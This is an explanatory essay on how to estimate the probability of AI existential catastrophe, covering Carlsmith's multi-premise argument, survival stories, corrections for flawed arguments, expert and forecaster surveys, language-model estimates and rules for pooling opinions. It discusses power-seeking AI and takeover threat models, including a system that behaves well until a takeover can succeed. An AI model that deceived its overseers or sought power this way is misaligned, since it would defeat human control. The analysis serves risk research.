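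In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates dealt with such uncertainty by letting the conditional probabilities vary widely. His best estimate was 1.6%, and he concluded that the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%. Someone could agree with that conclusion and still assign catastrophe a much higher probability. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the right figure is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The right figure is then probably below 3%, but the fair price of a bet on catastrophe would be based on the average, 5.9%.

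The table shows Carlsmith's credences from 2021. In May 2022 he added a note that put the total above 10%, without revising the individual credences. Raising all six by ten points would be enough. Someone who now regards the first two premises as settled and keeps the other four credences gets 9.9%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith wrote of a "double-digit" probability that AI would destroy the entire future of the human species. He gave no deadline or list of premises, so we can't tell which parts of the argument he had come to find more convincing.

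### How the number of premises affects the answer

Multiplication gives the right answer only if each credence is conditional on the earlier premises. By the fifth premise, we have to imagine a world in which companies deployed dangerous agents, nobody responded adequately to the warning signs, and the agents have already done enormous damage. Carlsmith warned that people may find this hard. Someone who answers for today's world instead will probably give a number that is too low.

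An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a dangerous world, where each of six premises independently has a 90% chance of being true, or a safe one, where each has a 30% chance. Each premise then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying the six together gives 4.7%. The correct probability that all six are true is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, which is 26.6%. Multiplication gives the same result if each premise's probability assumes the earlier ones are true, which makes it 60% for the first, 75% for the second, 84% for the third and so on. The probabilities rise because each true premise is evidence that we live in the dangerous world.

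The number of premises can also bias the result. Many people hesitate to be more than, say, 80% sure of any claim about the distant future. Multiplying three premises at 80% gives 51%, six gives 26% and twelve gives 7%, even if the twelve only divide the original three more finely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post presenting Carlsmith's draft, thought the 5% estimate was far too low and guessed that the main disagreement about method was over this fallacy.

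To test for the effect, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises. He gave 65% to strategic agents becoming feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to deployed agents then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.55%, but this is a weak check, because Carlsmith was already used to the longer version and tried to keep the two consistent. They are still slightly inconsistent. The short version doesn't require strong incentives, so it covers every scenario in the long version and some others, and its probability should be at least 5.14%, the unrounded product of the long version's six premises. Carlsmith rounded both to 5% and regarded small differences as noise, which is reasonable for numbers this uncertain.

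A single question such as "Will AI take over?" can hide how many things would have to happen first, so fewer premises are not automatically better. It is more useful to ask people for the probability of each premise and of the whole argument. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions, about Carlsmith's premises. According to Carlsmith's 2023 report, *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, their median for the whole argument was 1%, but multiplying their medians for the separate premises gives 0.2%.

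The superforecasters may have failed to take the earlier premises as given, but using medians can also cause such a gap by itself. For two premises, one forecaster might give probabilities of 10% and 90%, a second 20% and 20%, and a third 90% and 10%. Their products are 9%, 4% and 9%, so the median product is 9%, but the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%.

### Four ways to survive

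Carlsmith's method asks what would have to happen for humanity to lose power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), asked instead what would have to happen for humanity to survive. The three philosophers describe four possibilities:

1. Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
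3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
4. Oversight: some AI systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

If these are the only ways to survive, humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each story has a 50% chance of success once the previous ones have failed, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each story 10% gets 66%, and a strong optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. Someone who puts most hope in alignment, with chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% in the order of the list, gets 21.6%. Someone who puts most hope in a ban, with chances of 5%, 30%, 20% and 10%, gets 47.9%.

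These figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. They cover a few thousand years instead of the period to 2070, and they include extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their own lives. They exclude a future in which AI systems rule but leave people a good deal of personal freedom, even though that would be a permanent loss of control.

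The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, because every premise that could be false is a way to survive. His six credences imply successive survival chances of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. Adding survival stories lowers the probability of destruction just as adding premises does. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the probability of destruction is 1.6% with six stories and 0.4% with eight.

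According to *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), people in these debates usually assume that humanity will continue and ask what could go wrong, whereas this method has them assume destruction and ask what could save us. This matters because people tend to be wary of any specific story about the future, whether it ends well or badly. If they give low probabilities to the steps towards catastrophe, multiplying them makes catastrophe look very unlikely, but if they are just as doubtful about each way of surviving, the resulting probability of catastrophe is large.

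Splitting the question into separate dangers raises the estimate. If there are six independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9⁶, or 53%, which leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. An estimate that covers only one route can therefore leave out much of the risk. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in another essay contest, assumes that people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person across most tasks, by 2070. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control at about 6%, and the chance through all AGI-related routes at about 12%.

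Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%. They argue that even someone who is 80% sure of a plateau must put the chance of surviving extremely powerful AI at 75% or more to bring the total risk down to 5%, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The arithmetic is correct, but 75% is hard to justify only if alignment and oversight are as difficult as they claim.

Their argument against oversight is that small risks accumulate. A steady risk of 0.1% a year would produce an 86% chance of destruction over 2,000 years. They also argue that each new AI capability may bring a dangerous period before safety methods catch up. But the total risk depends heavily on whether the annual risk stays steady. If the annual risk started at 0.1% and halved every 50 years, the total would never exceed about 7%.

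Their argument against alignment is that powerful AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours, because resources are scarce and people will try to control the systems. Svarc (2025) replies in *Defending Alignment* that this argument does not substantiate the claim that such systems would enter destructive conflict with humanity. Someone persuaded by Svarc would assign a higher probability to alignment, and the same multiplication would then give a lower risk.

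### Scenarios nobody listed

Both methods can miss possibilities. Carlsmith acknowledged that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises were false, for example if someone built the agents out of scientific curiosity. He called his estimate a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

Leaving a scenario off the list of survival stories can also lead people to overestimate the risk. Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, describes a future with many extremely powerful AI systems, some of them beyond human control. No system takes over, because the others would stop it, much as no single person has been able to conquer everyone else. Cappelen and colleagues classify this as a kind of oversight. Dung answers that the classification doesn't matter if people didn't have the scenario in mind when they estimated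 the chance that oversight would succeed. Their estimate would have been too low, so they would have overestimated the risk.

Adding a fifth story called "anything else" makes the list complete, but we still don't know what probability to give it. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how arbitrary the choice is. If we give "anything else" a 50% chance of success, the earlier risk of 6.25% falls to 3.125%. If we then discover that it contains four different stories and give each of those 50%, the risk falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for either a number or a range, only for a probability conditional on our assumptions about the unlisted stories.

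That conclusion seems too strong, because nobody has to reapply the principle of indifference whenever they divide a category. Someone with good reason to give "anything else" 50% could keep that total and split it among the four new stories. The example does show that a 50% assigned without such a reason determines the answer.

Grossi also shows that the same assumption can make the risk too low. Powerful AI might be our best tool for overseeing other AI, but we could use it only if we had already succeeded at alignment. Suppose oversight has a 50% chance of success, and half of that chance depends on aligned AI. If alignment has failed, oversight has only a 25% chance, and the total risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If a third of the chance of oversight depends on aligned AI and another third on a research ban, the total risk is 10.4%.

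Grossi calls doubt about which scenarios exist "state-space uncertainty" and doubt about what will follow from a choice "option uncertainty". An attempted ban involves option uncertainty because it could slow safety research and then collapse, leaving people to face powerful AI with outdated methods of oversight. The survival stories treat a failed ban and no attempt at a ban as the same outcome, although the chances of oversight afterwards could differ considerably. A larger model could separate them, but it would need more conditional probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

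Dung proposes using both methods together. Arguments for catastrophe give a lower bound because they leave out other routes to it, and survival stories give an upper bound because they leave out other ways to escape. If we take Carlsmith's 5% as the lower bound and the pessimist's 66% as the upper bound, the range is almost as wide as the initial disagreement of 2% to 75%. If we instead take the strong optimist's 0.01% as the upper bound, it is below the lower bound. Dung regards such a conflict as a useful sign that at least one estimate is wrong, but we can't tell from it which one, since the listed probabilities may be wrong even if no scenario is missing.

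### The chance that the argument is unsound

An argument can list all its premises and still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) studied this problem in *Probing the Improbable* for very unlikely risks, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. When scientists calculate the probability of a disaster, the result is conditional on their argument being sound.

Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. The disaster can happen whether or not A is true, so we add the probabilities of the two cases, as in the earlier split of p(doom) by whether anyone builds superintelligence:

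P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a flaw. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then contributes just under one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

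A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish errors in the background theory, in the model built from it, and in the calculations. Even short calculations can contain errors. The preprint of *AI Survival Stories* describes someone who gives each of four stories a 5% to 25% chance, and puts the lower end of the resulting risk at 24%, but the correct figure is 0.75⁴, or 32%. Grossi describes the rise from 6.25% to 9.4% as roughly 33%, when it is 50%.

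For a product like Carlsmith's, A has to mean that the premises fit together, that they divide up the future sensibly, and that the credences are reasonable. It can't mean that all the premises are true, because the product already allows for their being false. Carlsmith had doubts of this kind. He wrote that the whole picture felt like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future generally turn out to be wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his credences, so applying the formula to his 5% for the same reasons would count them twice.

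### Correcting a high estimate

Ord and colleagues point out that the correction raises very low estimates, because almost any other value is higher, and likewise lowers very high ones. Suppose an argument, if sound, gives catastrophe a probability of 95%. The table shows the corrected probability for different values of the two unknowns.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Catastrophe 1% likely if it is unsound | 10% likely | 50% likely |
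|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.6% | 86.5% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 48% | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 18.5% | 54.5% |

Yampolskiy's 99.99% is very hard to sustain under this correction. Even if catastrophe were certain given a sound argument and 50% likely given a flawed one, 99.99% would require the chance of a flaw to be no more than one in 5,000. That is a lower error rate than Ord and colleagues would expect of published science. The strong optimist's 0.01% has the same weakness. If there is a 5% chance that the reasons for optimism are mistaken, and the risk is 6.25% in that case, the corrected figure is 0.32%, about 32 times higher.

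Moderate estimates change less, and they can rise or fall. If Carlsmith's argument has an 80% chance of being sound, a 1% risk if the argument is unsound would lower his estimate from 5.1% to 4.3%, and a 10% risk would raise it to 6.1%.

The probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound is the hardest to estimate. A person could use the credence they had before hearing the argument, but people disagree about that too. Or they could add up the probabilities of other routes to catastrophe, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus, but each of those needs its own argument.

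Historical comparisons are another possible source. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, and argues that none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. But a person who rejects every comparison still has to choose a number for the formula or report only a range.

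To use expert opinion to turn a theoretical argument into a probability, we would need to know what the experts would believe if the argument failed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and a concerned group put it at 20%. Both groups had already taken the well-known arguments into account, so we can't work out from their overall estimates what they would believe without one of them.

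The probability assigned to catastrophe if the argument is unsound matters most to people who distrust the argument. Suppose again that catastrophe is 95% likely if the argument is sound. Someone who is 90% sure the argument is sound gets an overall probability of 85.5% using the sceptics' figure for the unsound case, and 87.5% using the concerned group's. For someone who is only 10% sure, the results are 9.6% and 27.5%.

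Ord and colleagues explain that a second argument can reduce the dependence on this unknown term if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 50% chance of being unsound, there is only a 25% chance that both are. Carlsmith's argument and Hinton's argument about subgoals are not independent, because both fail if future AI systems do not make plans in pursuit of goals.

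## What experts and forecasters answer when asked for a number

Few people can check Carlsmith's premises themselves, so most rely on people who know more about AI. Over the past decade, researchers have asked thousands of experts and forecasters for a probability of AI catastrophe. The median answer ranges from below 1% in some groups to 25% or higher in others. Much of the difference comes from who answers and how the question is worded.

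### Surveys and panels in 2026

In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. We can't work out a p(doom) from this opinion about policy. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% might want a slowdown because so much is at stake, and someone who puts it at 50% might oppose one because they expect a less careful developer to build these systems first.

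The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers. In the ninth survey, in May and June 2026, the institute asked for the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Superforecasters gave the higher figure here, although they have usually given much lower probabilities of extinction than AI experts.

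*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran with 272 AI experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk if companies and governments carried on as usual, and for five if companies and governments adopted practical safeguards.

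The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or what it calls civilisation-scale intangible harms. This is a much lower threshold than extinction, and a cyberattack that killed nobody but caused $100 billion in losses would meet it. The highest average probability the experts gave was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) misreported this as a share of experts, under the headline "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities".

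We can't add up the 24 probabilities, because one event can belong to several categories. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 89% or more if the risks were independent, but 21.5% if they overlapped completely. A 21.5% chance every five years compounds to 70% over 25 years, which is close to the standing panel's 62%, although the panel's event has a much lower death threshold.

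The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published a survey of national security specialists in September 2026 and discusses it in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. A third of the respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control, according to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. If "expected" means a credence above 50%, the group's average credence was at least 16%. Yet 60% of the same respondents gave less than a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2050. Some of them may think people could lose control of AI without dying in large numbers.

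### From small losses to large ones

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project that involves Tetlock, uses AI systems as the forecasters. They estimate the chance of disasters ranging from one that costs a billion pounds or kills a thousand people to one that kills a tenth of humanity. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Hubinger put the chance of a worse event, by a much earlier date, at more than twice that 5%.

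People can observe the smaller losses and use them to estimate the larger ones. To do that, they need to know how often small disasters happen and how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. For many natural hazards, the number of events above a given size falls roughly as a power of that size. If the same were true of AI, and N(x) were the expected number of AI disasters that kill at least x people, then

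N(x) = N(1,000) × (1,000/x)^a,

where a higher value of a makes large disasters rarer. Suppose we expect one AI disaster with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050. A billion deaths is a million times as many. The expected number of disasters on that scale is one in a million if a is 1, one in a thousand if a is 0.5, and about 3% if a is 0.25.

A few small disasters would give us a rough idea of N(1,000) but hardly any information about a, which we can estimate only from disasters of many different sizes. Small errors in a matter over such a long extrapolation. For example, raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 makes a disaster with a billion deaths four times rarer.

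The formula also assumes that the largest disasters are bigger versions of the small ones, which is plausible for cyberattacks and for terrorists who use AI to design a weapon. It is less plausible for the takeover that Carlsmith describes, because a system planning one would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed. If accidents contribute 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a billion deaths and a takeover contributes 2, even complete knowledge of accidents would cover only about 5% of the risk.

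Small disasters also change what people do. If AI killed a thousand people next year, governments might impose controls that made a larger disaster less likely. Forecasters would then be wrong to treat the deaths only as evidence that more will follow.

### Who answers

The most widely cited figure comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023, it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asked 1,321 of them, without specifying a time frame, how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

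The researchers' median answer was 5%, but they were far from a consensus. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, so the upper half of the answers must have averaged at least 27%.

Only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics stayed away for the same reason, the median is too high, though the low response rate could also have biased it downwards.

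A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, without mentioning extinction. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concluded that most were not fixated on extinction. That doesn't conflict with a median of 5%, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may worry more about misinformation that they consider nearly certain.

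Groups with a professional or personal interest in AI risk give much higher figures. In 2021, people working on long-term AI risk at organisations such as OpenAI gave medians of 20% and 30% on two questions about AI drastically reducing the value of the future. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys all produced notably lower figures. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in the field gave a median of 25%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before the event began. The organisers used almost the same question as AI Impacts but added the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to imagine that nobody would try to prevent the catastrophe.

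| Group | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with "unimpeded" added | between 40% and 60% | 50.5% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Same question as the AI researchers | 10% | 10.2% |

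People who specialise in AI risk have thought about it more than most machine-learning researchers, which is a reason to trust them. But many chose the work because they already thought the danger was serious, so the group's concern partly reflects who joined it. Interviews have the same problem. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that 20 of 25 researchers considered automating AI research one of the most severe risks, but the interviewers had picked people who worked at leading AI companies or had published on self-improving AI.

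People who state a figure publicly are an even less representative group. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no stated time frame. It also lists Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

In an email survey of 111 AI professionals, the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with concepts such as "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind Hinton's argument about subgoals. Only 21% of respondents had heard of that term. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may look for arguments. If learning the arguments causes the worry, the experts' testimony adds little to the arguments themselves.

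### A tournament and an adversarial collaboration

80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters and experts made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. At the end, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. For a disaster in which AI kills at least 10% of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.1%, respectively.

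Experts and superforecasters gave similar probabilities to an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, but differed by a factor of almost six over the death of a tenth of humanity. Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of that larger disaster gives 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, so they roughly agree about how often such a disaster would lead to extinction. They mostly disagree about whether AI could cause hundreds of millions of deaths rather than dozens. This comparison is rough because it combines medians from different years and different people.

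Forecasters can't be paid after an extinction they correctly predicted, so the organisers instead rewarded people for accurately predicting other participants' answers. This gives forecasters a reason to take the question seriously and consider other people's evidence. However, someone who believes that everyone else is wrong earns more by predicting their mistaken answers than by correcting them.

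The institute then tried to find out why the groups disagreed. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people from the two sides. All the concerned participants were experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments, but neither group moved substantially towards the other. The concerned group ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, so the concerned group's odds were still about 200 times the sceptics'.

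Participants also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point. This supports the LessWrong essay's claim that rival outlooks can agree on nearly everything we'll observe in the near future. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. That outcome is broader than extinction, but the answers suggest that the groups disagree partly about timing.

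McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, developed a more systematic way to find informative questions. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, which produced 75 questions. In a conditional tree, an expert names an event that would change their estimate, gives its probability, and then states what their estimate would be if the event happened and if it didn't. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must equal the current estimate. Suppose an expert's estimate is 10% and would rise to 30% after an event they consider 20% likely. It must then fall to 5% if the event doesn't happen, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. An expert who says the event would triple their estimate but its absence would change nothing has made a mistake.

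### Different answers to nearly the same question

AI Impacts randomly assigned its respondents one of several versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% both with no deadline and with a deadline of 100 years. It was 10% when the question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. But catastrophes caused by a failure of control are only some of those AI could cause, so they can't be more likely than the whole set. The median was probably higher because naming a specific cause made the danger easier to imagine.

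AI Impacts' *FAQ* treats the similar medians as evidence that the result is robust. The medians do show that a typical researcher is unlikely to give 0.01% to one version of the question and 50% to another. But a change of wording that should have lowered the answer doubled it, so the difference between 5% and 10% means little.

The wording had a bigger effect on a question about timing in the same survey. Some researchers estimated when machines without help could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116. The second date is 69 years later, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation.

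Reports can also misstate the question that forecasters answered. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities, because an expert who is sure that progress will be slow could still expect 23% of the panel to say it had been rapid. The institute changed its report after commenters on *Introducing LEAP* objected.

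The largest effect came from changing the answer format. In research connected with the tournament, members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. When others answered in the form "1 in X" and were shown the odds of some familiar rare events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

Neither format shows what people really believed. Many people use 5% to mean "unlikely but possible", and few would think of typing 0.00001%, while the examples of rare events may have encouraged people to think of tiny numbers. Most of them probably had no credence precise enough to stay the same when the format changed. AI researchers know more about AI than the public does, but they also gave their 5% as a percentage, and studying machine learning doesn't teach people to estimate very small probabilities.

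### The agreement of 241 language models

In November 2026, Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' estimates varied far less than the researchers' had, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points compared with 23. The middle 90% of the models' estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Loss of control over AI was listed as the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers.

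Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and may suggest a consensus that people don't have. The models learned from much the same text, which probably includes the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to sources such as surveys, experts or forecasters. Treating the 241 answers as independent would make them overwhelming evidence, because even a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favour of catastrophe for each answer would multiply the odds by more than nine billion.

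More expensive models gave higher estimates. The typical figure rose from 7.0% for a model that costs $0.03 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text) to 13.2% for one that costs $16. Price is a rough guide to capability. More capable models may assess the danger better, but they may also have memorized more of what worried experts have written. Longer reasoning hardly changed the models' estimates, though it raised the upper end of their ranges. Almost half of the variation in single answers came from the same model answering the same prompt differently, so a single p(doom) from a chatbot is weak evidence even of what that chatbot usually answers.

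Human experts are more independent of one another than language models are, but they also read the same papers, work at the same companies and hear about each other's estimates. A survey of 1,321 researchers therefore contains much less evidence than 1,321 separate investigations would. The difference is hard to quantify, and it matters for any formula that pools their answers.

### Whether short-term skill carries over

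Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about politics and economics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites research showing that they stay accurate from one year to the next, so their success isn't just luck. AI systems are now building similar track records. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a start-up founder's claim that the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. These markets give forecasters constant feedback on similar questions, but forecasters get no such feedback on extinction.

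Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have now resolved. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts' probability was 3.7 times as high. With that likelihood ratio, someone who had trusted the two groups equally would raise their trust in the experts' forecasts of AI progress from 50% to 79%.

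The Olympiad result is a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress, but not necessarily about extinction. A superforecaster may have expected slow progress and also believed that people would keep control of very capable systems. The result is evidence against only the first belief. Across all the resolved questions, including those on subjects other than AI, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had little relation to their views on extinction. So we can't tell from the tournament's results which group to believe about extinction.

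Evidence about longer horizons is scarce, because collecting it means making careful forecasts and then waiting decades. Tetlock and several colleagues did this with forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Anyone judging an expert's forecast of AI catastrophe therefore has to decide whether the subject is more like nuclear proliferation, where specialists know of technical obstacles and secret programmes, or more like the break-up of states. Unlike an AI catastrophe, both had happened before the forecasts were made.

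A forecasting record would have to include many questions about improbable events to settle whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth. Suppose experts gave 3% and superforecasters gave 0.4% on each of 100 independent questions, and none of the events happened. The probability of that result is 5% if the experts are right and 67% if the superforecasters are, so the record would favour the superforecasters by 14 to 1. With ten questions, the ratio would be only 1.3 to 1. Nobody has a set of 100 resolved questions about AI disasters on which the groups disagree so sharply.

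In 2020, Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods people use to estimate existential risks, from statistical models and surveys to prediction markets. They judged each method by its rigour, its treatment of uncertainty, how easily researchers with few resources could use it, and its usefulness for communication and policy. They found no single best method, but complained that people in the field often cite figures from poor applications of a method when better ones exist. By those criteria, the institute's panel clearly improves on numbers from interviews, since its questions specify an event and a deadline and the experts write down their reasons. Those reasons are probably the most useful part for a listener, who can check them against other evidence but can't check the 3% that way.

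## Rules for combining differing estimates

Suppose a government asks three experts for the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100, and they answer 0.1%, 5% and 50%. These answers are invented, but they are no further apart than those of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. To report one figure, the government has to pool the answers with a formula. For estimates p₁ to pₙ, three formulas are common:

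1. The arithmetic mean is (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n. Here it is 55.1/3, or 18.4%.
2. The median is the middle estimate when all of them are in order, which is 5%.
3. The geometric mean of odds converts each estimate to odds, oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and takes the nth root of their product, (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n). Here the odds are 1/999, 1/19 and 1. Their product is 1/18,981 and its cube root is 1/26.7, which corresponds to a probability of 3.6%.

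The government could therefore report 18.4% or 3.6%, a fivefold difference, from the same expert estimates. The table shows the effect of one expert changing their estimate.

| Rule | Original answers | 0.1% becomes 0.001% | 50% becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 18.4% | 18.3% | 31.7% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.6% | 0.8% | 7.2% |

When a sceptic lowers their estimate a hundredfold, the mean hardly changes, but the result of the geometric rule changes a lot. A single answer of 0% makes that result 0%, whatever the other answers are. Some researchers in the AI Impacts survey answered 0%, so anyone applying the geometric rule to the survey would first have to replace the zeros with some small number. If 5% of the answers were zeros, replacing them with 0.1% instead of 0.0001% would raise the pooled odds by about 40%.

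Each rule also corresponds to a way of scoring forecasts. According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, averaging corresponds to the Brier score and geometric pooling to the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If a catastrophe occurred, forecasts of 0.1% and 0.001% would get almost the same Brier score (0.998 and 0.99998) but quite different logarithmic scores (6.9 and 11.5). Choosing a rule therefore partly means deciding how much the difference between 0.1% and 0.001% matters.

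### What each rule preserves

When estimates are averaged, the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the experts gave that event. Suppose one expert gives 1% to extinction, 9% to survival without control and 90% to survival with control, and another gives 9%, 1% and 90%. The averages are 5%, 5% and 90%, so the pooled probability of catastrophe, meaning either of the first two outcomes, is 10%, the same as each expert's total.

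With more than two outcomes, the geometric rule takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and scales the means up so that they sum to 100%. Here the means are 3%, 3% and 90%, which become 3.125%, 3.125% and 93.75%. The pooled probability of catastrophe is 6.25%, although both experts put it at 10%. If the panel had asked only about "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the rule would have given 10%. The result depends on how the panel lists the outcomes, as it does under the principle of indifference.

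*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) presents a theorem that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, weighted averages are the only pooling rules that meet two conditions. First, the pooled probability of each event must depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Second, if the experts agree on every probability, the pooled probabilities must match theirs.

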